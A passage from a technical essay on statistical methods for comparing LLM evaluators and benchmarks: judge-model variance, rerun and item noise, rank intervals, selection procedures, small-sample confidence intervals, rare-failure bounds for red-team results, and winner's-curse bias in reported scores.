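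Sharing a judge model also limits the claim. Suppose JADES's true lead over StrongReject varies from one judge model to another with a standard deviation of τ. With one judge model and n replies, the variance of the estimated lead is

τ² + s²/n,

where s² is the variance of the paired differences. More replies shrink only the second term. If τ is 2 points, the standard error for a claim about other judge models can't fall below 2 points, even with a million replies. One judge model also gives no way of estimating τ. Mu's results therefore support a claim about these procedures with this judge. A claim about the procedures in general would require repeating the comparison with several judge models and treating each one as an observation.

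When people compare whole benchmarks, each model tested is an observation, and models from the same family form a cluster. If the correlation ρ within a family were 0.5, the 11 models that Qian and colleagues used would provide about as much information as six unrelated models. *GYROval* estimates that with 11 to 20 models as clusters, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% actually have an error rate of 8% to 12%.

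Benchmarks can also be near copies of one another. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) combined 148 benchmarks into one ranking of models, then added copies of some of them. When all benchmarks had equal weight, the copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places. Dividing weight among benchmarks with similar descriptions made the ranking more stable, reducing the average move to 0.63 places, but it didn't clearly improve predictions of how models would rank on unseen benchmarks.

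### Item noise and rerun noise

Running an evaluation again on the same items can give a different score, because language models choose their words partly at random. This is rerun noise. Item noise comes from having one set of items instead of another, and it would remain even if every answer were always the same. If a team runs each of n items K times and averages the results for each item, the variance of the average score is

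(V_item + V_rerun / K) / n.

Adding items reduces both V_item and V_rerun, but repeating runs reduces only V_rerun. When methods are compared on the same items, both terms refer to the paired differences.

Suppose model A always answers the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B always answers the same 52 correctly. Repeated runs would show B ahead every time, but another 100 questions of the same kind could easily put A ahead. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (December 2025) gives this example and criticises benchmark developers who report only the variation between runs as their uncertainty.

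The study measured both kinds of noise in paired comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, it used about 1,000 answers per question from each model. It had two main findings:

- The total noise was predictable. With one answer per question, the standard error of the paired difference was usually close to that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n).
- Rerun noise was usually larger than item noise at ordinary settings. On MATH500, the standard error from item noise was typically less than half of the one from rerun noise.

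Averaging several runs can therefore make comparisons much more sensitive. The study gives these approximate figures for HumanEval's 164 problems:

| Analysis | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs | 2 to 4 points |

To measure item noise separately, a team has to subtract the rerun noise that remains after averaging. With five answers per question on MATH500, uncorrected estimates of item variance were typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

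The study uses only data from benchmarks that mark answers as right or wrong, and it doesn't account for clustering. The pattern may be different for evaluators. If the rule for total noise applied to JADES and StrongReject, about 29 to 38 of the 400 replies would be discordant. The difference between them is significant with 31 discordant replies but not with 33, so the rule wouldn't determine whether it is significant.

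Suppose that, in the same comparison, 41 replies are discordant and rerun noise makes up two-thirds of the paired variance. Ten runs would reduce the standard error from 1.6 points to about 1.0, but no number of runs could reduce it below 0.9 or add to the five attack types.

Repeated verdicts on one reply also form a cluster. Ten verdicts on each of 400 replies are not 4,000 independent observations, so Miller recommends averaging the verdicts for each item before calculating the standard error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to a judge's repeated verdicts. If the verdicts on a reply have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them carry less information than two independent verdicts.

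Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against lowering it to remove rerun noise unless people will use the model at the lower temperature. Lowering it can turn rerun noise into item noise, which averaging over reruns can't remove. For example, suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions, which gives an item variance of 1/12. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the item variance rises to 1/4.

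Removing rerun noise also makes very small differences statistically significant. If B has a 61% chance of being right on each question and A has 60%, enough runs will make B's lead significant even with only 100 questions.

### Rank intervals and the choice of unit

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much a ranking depends on what counts as an observation. They used results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and sampled 100 questions from each subject. Every model had answered each question with 100 different wordings of the prompt, which gives 570,000 answers per model.

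They calculated a rank confidence interval for each model, which gives the range of places it could truly hold. With 1 as the best rank, the procedure for one model is as follows:

1. Run a paired t-test against each of the 14 other models in each direction, to see whether the other model is better and whether it is worse.
2. Correct the 14 p-values in each direction with Holm's method. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.025/14, the next with 0.025/13 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large.
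3. Set the best possible rank to 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better.
4. Set the worst possible rank to 15 minus the number of models that are significantly worse.

If three models are significantly better and ten are significantly worse, the interval runs from rank 4 to rank 5.

For a model chosen before seeing the results, the interval contains the model's true rank with at least 95% probability. This guarantee does not hold for a model chosen because it ranked first. To cover that case, Neuhof and Benjamini correct all 210 one-sided tests together, which gives wider intervals that all contain their models' true ranks simultaneously with 95% probability.

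The average difference between two models is the same whatever the unit of analysis, but the unit changes the number of observations and how much they vary, and therefore the standard error.

| Unit | Observations | Where the conclusion applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | This set of questions and prompts | Each model has a single possible rank |
| Prompt wording | 100 | New wordings, same questions | Almost as clear as with single answers |
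| Subject | 57 | New subjects, same wordings | Intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth |

Suppose one model leads another by 1 point on average, and the lead has a standard deviation of 1 point across wordings and 5 points across subjects. If wordings are the unit of analysis, the standard error is 0.1 points, so the lead is ten standard errors. If subjects are the unit, the standard error is 0.66 points, and the same lead is 1.5 standard errors.

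The intervals could be wider simply because there are fewer subjects than wordings. To check, Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the prompt analysis with 57 randomly chosen wordings and got consistent results. The wider intervals therefore came mainly from the larger variation between subjects.

They also ranked the models within single subjects, using either the 100 questions or the 100 wordings as the unit of analysis. The ranks were more uncertain when questions were the unit. In that case, the models fell into several distinct groups in clinical knowledge, but almost no differences between them were significant in virology.

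Neuhof and Benjamini then counted one model as better only if it led by more than 2 points. The models that had each held a single rank now had overlapping intervals with all three units. With 570,000 answers there was almost no statistical uncertainty, so most of that overlap reflects gaps that are real but small. With subjects as the unit, an overlap can also mean that 57 subjects are too few to tell, and the intervals don't distinguish these cases.

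Another analysis excluded 27 subjects in which nearly all the models could rank in the top three. This focuses the ranking on subjects where the models differ, but it also changes the quality score. A model that leads by 4 points on the other 30 subjects and ties on those 27 leads by only about 2 points overall. The smaller lead matters to anyone who will use the model on all 57 subjects.

Neuhof and Benjamini's companion paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), gives a method for predicting a model's rank on a new task. The method calculates a rank interval for the model on each existing task, then takes a low quantile of the lower ends and a high quantile of the upper ends. With N tasks, the error allowed for this step must be at least 2/(N + 1), or the predicted interval covers every rank. If each attack type counted as a task, JailbreakQR's five types would support at most 67%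 confidence, and 95% confidence would require at least 39 types.

The companion paper also tested intervals built by repeatedly resampling the data and re-ranking the models. When some models were truly tied, these intervals contained the true ranks only about 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests.

### Which selection procedures allow dependence

Bechhofer's original procedure and those of Rinott and of Dieker and Kim assume that different methods' results are independent, so they suit evaluations in which each method has its own items, such as safety suites with separate prompts. The procedures of Clark and Yang and of Kim and Nelson allow any correlation between methods, because they estimate the variance of the paired differences in results for each pair of methods.

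A procedure that Barry Nelson and Frank Matejcik published in 1995 assumes that this variance is the same for every pair, which allows it to pool the data:

1. Run all k methods on the same n₀ items, and average the estimated variances of the paired differences over all pairs to get S².
2. Set the total number of items to N = g²S²/δ², rounded up, or to n₀ if that is larger.
3. Run every method on the remaining items, and select the one with the highest average.

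The constant g comes from a multivariate t distribution and is about 2.24 for six methods, n₀ = 100 and 95% confidence. If 10% of items are discordant for every pair and the margin is 2 points, N is about 1,250, compared with 1,400 for Clark and Yang's procedure.

The same data also give an interval for each method's lead over the best of the others. The interval extends δ on either side of the observed lead, but a lower end above zero or an upper end below zero is set to zero. If δ is 2 points and the winner leads the runner-up by 2.75 points, the interval runs from 0 to 4.75. The user can be 95% confident that no other method is better, but not that the winner leads by 2 points.

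The equal-variance assumption is doubtful for Mu's six evaluators because HarmBench uses a different judge from the other five, so Kim and Nelson's procedure is safer here. Suppose the paired variance is 0.14 for the five pairs that include HarmBench and 0.08 for the other ten. The average is still 0.10, so the equal-variance procedure would collect about 1,250 items, but the pairs with HarmBench need about 1,750.

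All of these procedures assume that the items are independent. They estimate variance from the spread of single items, which doesn't reflect correlation between items in the same cluster. For example, suppose a team plans for 1,250 independent items but collects ten replies to each question, and the paired differences within a question have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, and if the best of six evaluators leads each of the others by exactly 2 points, the chance of selecting it falls from 95% to about 83%.

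The remedy is to treat each cluster as one observation. The team averages each evaluator's results over the replies to each question and enters those averages into the procedure. The team then needs about 240 questions with ten replies each, or 2,400 replies. In Kim and Nelson's procedure, each new observation is then a new question with all its replies. If some questions have more replies than others, unweighted averages still give every question equal weight, so the quality score measures agreement per question instead of per reply.

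To support a claim about new attack types, an analysis has to count each attack type as one observation. In the invented split for JADES and StrongReject, the paired differences had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across attack types. If the paired differences between all six evaluators varied as much, a 95% guarantee at a 2-point margin would require at least 35 attack types. JailbreakQR has five, and labelling more replies to those five would not make up for the 30 missing types.

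## When results are not normally distributed

Most of the formulas so far treat the average difference between two methods as normally distributed. Single results are never normally distributed, because a verdict either matches the reference label or doesn't. But by the central limit theorem, the average of enough independent results is close to normal whatever the distribution of the single results, provided their variance is finite. The number of results needed depends on that distribution.

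If an evaluator agrees with the labels on 97% of replies, it makes about 30 errors in 1,000 replies, give or take five or six, and a normal curve describes that variation well. In 30 replies it makes 0.9 errors on average, and 40% of samples contain none. For those samples, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the evaluator's accuracy. In a paired comparison, the score difference is nonzero only on discordant items, where one evaluator is right and the other is wrong. A set of 400 replies is therefore a fairly large sample if 40 are discordant, but a tiny one if only four are.

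The distribution of a ratio score such as F1 approaches normal more slowly as the sample grows, because chance affects both the numerator and the denominator. If 10 of 100 replies are harmful, F1 depends on those 10 and on any false alarms.

### When the first stage finds no variance

Procedures that estimate a variance in a first stage, such as Rinott's, are especially vulnerable to non-normal results. Suppose judge A gives exactly the human mark on 95% of replies but is 80 points off on the other 5%. Its quality score, 100 minus the error, averages 96. Judge B is always slightly off, by 2 points on average, so it averages 98 and is better by the full margin of 2 points.

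A first stage of 20 replies has a 36% chance of including none of A's large errors. A's estimated variance is then zero and its average is 100, so Rinott's procedure collects no more results for A and selects it. The procedure should be wrong at most 5% of the time, but here it is wrong at least 36% of the time. With a first stage of 100 replies, the chance of missing all of A's large errors falls to 0.6%.

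Yes-or-no verdicts cause the same problem. Suppose one evaluator leads another by 2 points and their verdicts differ on 5% of items. In a first stage of 30 items, the verdicts all match 21% of the time. The two scores are then tied and the estimated variance is zero, so a two-stage procedure stops and picks an evaluator at random, although it needs about 360 items for a 2-point margin. These ties alone make it pick the worse evaluator 11% of the time.

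Besides using a larger first stage, a team can set a minimum variance. One way is to add two imaginary items, one that only A gets right and one that only B gets right. In this example, the estimated variance becomes about 0.06 and the procedure continues to about 450 items. If the labels are yes-or-no, the team can also use thousands of unlabelled replies to measure how often A and B disagree.

### How often small-sample intervals contain the truth

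Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), tested how often a 95% interval contains the true score, which is called its coverage. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes, for a total of 80,000 datasets. With 100 items, the normal interval had 92.5% coverage. The other figures in the table come from an exact calculation for the same design.

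| Items | Coverage of the normal 95% interval | Tests with every item right or every item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 77% | 18% |
| 30 | 87% | 6% |
| 100 | 92.5% | 2% |

Most of the shortfall comes from tests in which the model gets everything right or everything wrong. The normal interval then has zero width, so it always misses the true accuracy. With 100 items, these tests account for about 2 of the missing 2.5 points.

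Averaging coverage over all success rates overstates how well the normal interval works at high rates, which good evaluators usually have. If the true agreement rate is 95%, a sample of 30 items contains no errors 21% of the time, and the interval's coverage is only about 78%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* simulated fixed rates between 50% and 95%. At the higher rates, with fewer than 50 items, coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower.

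Two alternatives did well at all four sizes in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, keeps every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share p, but calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of from p. Solving for the end points, with z = 1.96, gives

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

Two alternatives to the normal interval are the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, the Wilson interval from 83.9% to 100%, and the Bayesian interval from 83.9% to 99.9%. The exact Clopper–Pearson method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

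The bootstrap, which resamples the observed items thousands of times and recalculates the score each time, did about as badly as the normal interval. If a sample contains no errors, none of its resamples can contain any.

This experiment favored the Bayesian interval because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other distributions, including one concentrated around 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank quickly as the samples grew. For claims of superiority or equivalence, an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

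### Where the normal approximation is good enough

Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of items. They deliberately avoid naming an exact threshold because the number of items needed depends on the case. They still argue for using the alternatives, which they say are about as easy to calculate and no worse in large samples.

That is convincing for a single agreement rate. But the normal approximation is useful in comparisons because it handles clusters, repeated runs and paired differences with small changes to one formula, and most selection procedures rely on it. At JailbreakQR's size, it also gives nearly the same interval as Wilson's method. For JADES's 92.3% agreement, the normal interval is 89.6% to 94.9% and the Wilson interval is 89.2% to 94.5%. Counting attack types instead of replies had a far larger effect in the earlier example. With a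 few hundred items and at least a few dozen errors or discordant items, dependence between items is usually a bigger problem than non-normality.

### Rare failures

Safety tests often look for failures that hardly ever occur, and then even thousands of items may not be enough. Suppose a model gives no harmful reply to n prompts. If its true harm rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

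p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench therefore leaves an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one harmful reply in 174.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, calculates how much evidence such results provide. The table shows its figures for the chance that a model produces no harmful replies at three true harm rates.

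| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The analysis also calculates how far a result should shift the odds between a harm rate and half that rate. Finding no harmful responses on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5% over 1% by about 14, but the odds in favour of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3.

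A single harmful reply in 520 prompts can even count in a model's favour. It makes a harm rate of 0.5% more likely relative to 1%, because 520 prompts would produce on average about five harmful replies at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%.

Comparing two models' harm rates takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model. With 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. These figures assume those two harm rates and independent prompts.

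The part of the analysis most useful for choosing between evaluation methods covers tests that adapt their attacks to the model. Suppose one complete attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, while another succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. A failure of the first campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9, but a failure of the second multiplies them by only 1.5. Even five independent failures of the second would raise the odds less than one failure of the first. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a good test. Measuring a campaign's success rates against both groups requires models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, like the pairs used to validate SimpleAudit.

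Rare failures also make it too easy to claim equivalence. If two models each give no harmful reply to 520 prompts, the normal interval for the difference between their harm rates has zero width, so the models appear equivalent at any margin. But the data establish equivalence only for margins above 0.57 percentage points. A margin of 2 points would be useless here because harm rates of 0.05% and 0.5% would count as equivalent.

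### Better intervals for small comparisons

For yes-or-no verdicts, an exact version of McNemar's test avoids the normal approximation. If two evaluators are equally good, each discordant item, meaning one that only one of them judges correctly, is like a fair coin toss. With 41 discordant replies in JailbreakQR, JADES would be right on 26 and StrongReject on 15. The chance of at least 26 heads in 41 fair tosses, which is the exact one-sided p-value, is 5.9%. The normal approximation gives about 4%.

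The exact test is conservative because the number of heads can only be a whole number. A common compromise, the mid-p version, counts only half the probability of the observed result, which gives a p-value of 4.4% here. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the mid-p version for comparing two methods on fewer than 100 items.

A claim about a margin needs an interval for the difference, and the Bonett–Price interval is a simple one. It adds one discordant item in each direction, then applies the usual paired formula to the n + 2 items. If two evaluators judge 40 replies and none is discordant, the ordinary 90% interval has zero width, while the Bonett–Price interval extends 5.5 percentage points either side of zero. On JailbreakQR, where 41 replies are discordant, both intervals run from 0.1 to 5.4 points.

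In Arawjo's simulations of tests with 15 to 100 items, the Bonett–Price interval was much faster to calculate and had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. According to Arawjo, the Bayesian interval gets worse beyond about 125 items. This is probably because it relies on 10,000 random draws from the prior, and fewer of these draws fit the results as the amount of data grows. If so, a better algorithm could fix this without changing the prior.

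Arawjo found most bootstrap intervals too narrow. On paired yes-or-no data, none of the bootstrap versions reached the intended coverage, even with 100 items. A version that smooths the data reached the intended coverage for graded marks, but its intervals became wider than necessary as samples grew.

Other methods work well for particular designs. For paired differences in recall, *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* reports simulations in which Tango's score interval and some nonparametric intervals did best. Like the Wilson interval, Tango's calculates the standard error at each candidate value. Comparing safety suites that use separate prompts requires a method for independent samples. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* lists four that had better coverage than the normal interval in earlier studies. The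 simplest, by Agresti and Caffo, adds one success and one failure to each sample.

For F1, a large-sample formula gives the standard error as

√( F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN) ).

For the two judges whose F1 scores on the same 1,000 replies were 0.45 and 0.47, this gives about 0.04 each, or twice the gap between them. (An interval for the gap itself would have to use the pairing.)

The formula is unreliable in smaller samples, and so is the ordinary bootstrap. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* simulated F1 when 10% of texts belong to the class of interest. With 30 to 100 texts, the coverage of the bootstrap's 95% interval (how often it contains the true F1) rarely reached 90%. Adding one imaginary text to each of the four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) before resampling raised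 coverage to about 95% in almost every case. Bowyer and colleagues got similarly good coverage from a Bayesian model whose prior adds one to each count.

None of these corrections makes up for too little data. Recall depends only on the harmful replies, so JailMeter-Eva's 330 pairs provide just 73 observations for it. Estimating a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 harmful replies. If 10% of replies are harmful, a team has to label about 1,400 replies to find that many.

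### Why swapping labels can't test a margin

A permutation test also doesn't assume a normal distribution. For each item, it randomly swaps or keeps the two methods' results, as soft pairwise accuracy does with the scores of two translation systems. With yes-or-no verdicts, a swap matters only on discordant items, where it is equivalent to a fair coin toss, so the test gives the same result as the exact McNemar test.

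The permutation test's coin is fair only if the two methods are equally good. To show that JADES leads by more than 2 points, a test has to calculate the probabilities for a lead of exactly 2 points. With 41 discordant replies out of 400, JADES would then be right on about 24.5 of them on average instead of 20.5, and on 26 or more about 37% of the time instead of 5.9%. Using the permutation test's p-value to claim a lead of more than 2 points would greatly overstate the evidence.

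A biased coin doesn't fully solve the problem. If q is the true share of discordant items, a method that leads by δ should be right on a share of

½(1 + δ/q)

of them, and nobody knows q exactly. A score test estimates q on the assumption that the lead is exactly δ, and some exact tests use whichever value of q gives the largest p-value.

With graded marks, a researcher can subtract δ from every paired difference and then flip the signs at random. This test is exact only if the differences are distributed symmetrically around δ. Yes-or-no results can't be symmetric around a 2-point margin (δ = 0.02), because the shifted differences are −1.02, −0.02 and 0.98. The test still works approximately in large samples, but so does the normal test, which handles a margin directly. For non-inferiority, the normal test adds the size of the margin to the observed difference before dividing by the standard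 error, as *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* explains.

### What it costs to avoid normality

Agreement, and any other score with fixed limits, allows a guarantee that needs no approximation at all. Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent results that lie within known limits. Paired differences between yes-or-no results lie between −1 and 1. For a method that truly leads a rival by at least δ, the chance of not finishing ahead after n items is therefore at most

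e^(−nδ²/2).

With six evaluators, the best one has five rivals. Allowing each a 1% chance of overtaking it keeps the total error at 5%, which requires

n = 2 · ln(100)/δ² ≈ 23,000 items

for a margin of 2 points. The normal calculation with 10% discordant items and the same division of the error rate gives

n = 2.326² · 0.10/δ² ≈ 1,350 items.

(Bechhofer's method needed about 1,250 because it allows for the correlation between the five comparisons.)

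Hoeffding's inequality requires 17 times as many items mainly because it allows for the worst case, in which two evaluators disagree on every item and the paired variance is about 1 instead of 0.10. Bernstein's inequality uses a limit on the variance as well as on the results. If the team knows that no pair of evaluators disagrees on more than 10% of items, about 2,460 items are enough, without assuming normality. The team can check that limit on unlabelled replies, but it has to allow for some chance of error in the check.

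The team needs fewer labels if it labels only the replies on which the six evaluators do not all agree. If each pair of evaluators disagrees on 10% of the 23,000 replies, the team would need to label between 3,800 and 6,900 of them.

These bounds are rarely worth using for ordinary yes-or-no verdicts. With 1,350 items, a pair with 10% discordance has about 135 discordant items, which is enough for the normal approximation to be accurate. The bounds are more useful for marks with rare but very large errors, like those of judge A, because a moderate sample may miss those errors. They still assume that items are independent, so they don't account for clustered items.

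### What selection theory proves for non-normal results

Several selection procedures have guarantees for non-normal results, but only in the limit as the margin shrinks to zero. In *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure*, Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2015) prove such a guarantee for a procedure that Frazier published in 2014. Like Kim and Nelson's procedure, it drops methods as results arrive, but it doesn't divide the error rate among the rivals, so it tends to need fewer samples. Frazier's original proof assumed normal results, but the 2015 proof requires only that results be independent and have finite, known variances.

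The proof uses a sequence of problems in which δ and the gaps between the methods shrink together. Halving δ makes the procedure collect about four times as many results, so the running totals behave more and more like sums of normal results. In the limit, the probability of correct selection is at least the promised value.

A team with a margin of 2 points and a few hundred items therefore has no guarantee. The theorem gives no threshold for how small δ has to be, and it doesn't cover estimated variances or methods that share items. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier simulated 100 alternatives with a target of 90%. In one typical case the procedure always met the target, but it fell short for some values of δ when the best alternative had 100 times the variance of the others and the first stage had only 15 samples. The simulated results were normally distributed, so non-normality didn't cause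 the shortfall. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier recommend a first stage of 100 samples when the variances are unknown.

Shrinking the permitted error rate toward zero is a different problem from shrinking the margin toward zero. Dong and Zhu (2017) study both in *Three Asymptotic Regimes for Ranking and Selection with General Sample Distributions*. A team that wants an error rate of one in a million must account for very unusual samples, about which the central limit theorem gives little information. Proofs for that case rely on further assumptions, such as that results fall within a fixed range, as agreement rates do, or that extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution.

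For yes-or-no verdicts, a team can calculate the error rate directly in place of the missing theorem. Suppose only 3% of items are discordant and the best evaluator leads a rival by exactly 2 points. The normal formula with a 1% error rate requires 400 items. Only about 12 of them would be discordant, so the normal approximation is doubtful, but the directly calculated chance that the rival wins is only about 0.7%, counting half of the ties as wins. The formula is therefore safe in this case if the discordance rate is known. If a small first stage has to estimate that rate, the team again risks stopping too soon. Before buying labels, it can simulate the whole procedure several thousand times at the discordance rate it expects and count how often the procedure selects the best method.

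## Reporting the winner without overstating it

A team that has chosen an evaluator usually publishes the evaluator's name and agreement rate. That rate tends to be too high, because the top-scoring evaluator has often had more luck with the items than its rivals. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The bias comes from picking the highest score after seeing the results, so if someone names an evaluator beforehand, its score is neither too high nor too low on average.

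### How large the bias is

Suppose six evaluators all have a true agreement rate of 90%, and a team scores each on 400 items, so each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of six independent normal values is on average 1.27 standard deviations above their mean. The winner's score therefore exceeds its true rate by about 1.9 points on average, which is almost the 2-point margin, even though all six are equally good.

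If the evaluators judge the same items, the bias is usually smaller. Let σ be the standard error of each score and ρ the correlation between any two scores. Each score's error then has a part that all six share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves all six scores together, so it doesn't affect who wins. Only the other part matters, and the average bias is

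1.27 · σ · √(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.3 points.

The bias also shrinks when one evaluator is clearly best, because it then wins regardless of luck. In Mu's comparison, JADES's closest rival was StrongReject. If those two were equally good and 41 replies were discordant, the winner's score would be about 0.6 points too high on average and the loser's about 0.6 points too low, so the published lead would average 1.3 points.

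Leaderboards of models have the same problem with many more competitors. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias on 14 benchmarks as follows:

1. From a benchmark's N tasks, draw m tasks at random with replacement, where m is N^0.9 rounded down (268 for a benchmark of 500). Keep all the models' results on a task together.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks. Record how far the top model's score on them exceeds its score on the full benchmark.
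3. Average this excess over 5,000 draws and multiply it by √(m/N), because smaller samples exaggerate the luck.

The ordinary bootstrap draws N tasks with replacement and treats the observed gaps between models as real, although they are partly due to chance. Drawing fewer tasks makes random variation larger relative to those gaps, so nearly tied models swap ranks more often.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models shared first place with 79.2%. The correction lowers both to 78.3%. In 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

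Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on a random half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The average size of the bias at first place fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulated leaderboards with known true scores, it fell from 1.41 to 0.21. But the winner's root mean squared error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because subtracting the average bias doesn't remove the luck in a particular result. The correction accounts for the choice of tasks, but not for variation between runs or selective reporting.

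### Variants that nobody reports

The competitors include every version that someone scored on the same reference labels before deciding what to publish. If a developer tries 20 prompts for one evaluator and reports the best, the other 19 are competitors too, as are any rejected thresholds or judge models. The table gives the average bias when all the competitors are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points.

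| Candidates tried | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Small changes of threshold give nearly identical verdicts, so they belong towards the right of the table. Verdicts can differ much more between judge models. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran their evaluator on JailMeter-Eva with four judge models, and its agreement with the labels ranged from 79.4% to 97.3%. They also tried 11 values of one setting on 200 of the 330 pairs. Their headline figure is the highest of the four. Luck with the items is unlikely to explain that model's lead, since the next best was more than 5 points behind. They also say they chose the model mainly for its low cost.

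Still, the figure is for JailMeter with one judge model. When Mu ran JailMeter with a different judge model, it finished behind StrongReject, which agreed with 93.0% of the same labels. StrongReject had scored only 80.9% in Huang and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different judge models and temperatures, and StrongReject's scores differed by 12.1 points, about six times a 2-point margin.

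Huang and colleagues disclosed their trials, but many developers don't. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many undisclosed variants a published lead can withstand. They measure each variant's lead over a fixed rival in standard errors. If any two variants' leads have correlation r, and no variant is truly better than the rival, the chance that the largest of k leads exceeds z is at most the average of

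1 − Φ( (z − G)/√(1 − r) )^k

over G, the luck that all the variants share, which is normal with mean zero and variance r. (Φ is the standard normal distribution function.) For a given G, the k leads are independent, so the k-th power is the chance that all of them stay below z.

Their example uses 27 variants, the number of Llama 4 versions Meta tested on one platform before a release. If each variant's scores correlate at 0.5 with the rival's, the 27 tries require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the variants are. A lead then has to reach 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.645.

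If exactly one of the two methods is right on 41 replies, JADES's lead over StrongReject is 1.72 standard errors, just above the 1.64 needed for significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If someone had also tried another version of JADES on these labels, and the two versions' leads had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would be 1.92 and the lead would no longer be significant.

Yang and Chen applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 395 models' results on 28,659 items from six benchmarks. Only three of the 394 leads over the next-ranked model passed even the ordinary significance test, so hidden selection was a secondary problem for the other 391. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. If it had been selected as the best of 27 variants, its lead would remain significant only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for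 estimated inputs. Outsiders can't check these correlations because they never see the rejected variants.

The correlation has to be calculated for the score that decides the ranking. In one family of five related models, the correlation was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the items, but 0.46 for the average of the benchmark scores. The smaller of the two benchmarks had only 9% of the items but caused 91% of the random variation in that average. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single items.

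Several things change when the competitors are evaluators:

- New variants are much cheaper. Changing a threshold takes no new model calls, so a developer can try a hundred in a minute without thinking of them as experiments.
- A balanced accuracy score can have the same problem as the benchmark average. On JailMeter-Eva, the 73 successful jailbreaks determine half of it. Two prompts that give the same verdicts on nearly all the other 257 replies may still have quite different luck on those 73.
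- Trying many variants also favours those that repeat the annotators' mistakes. The advantage is real on these labels, so a correction for luck leaves it in place.

### Held-out labels or a statistical correction

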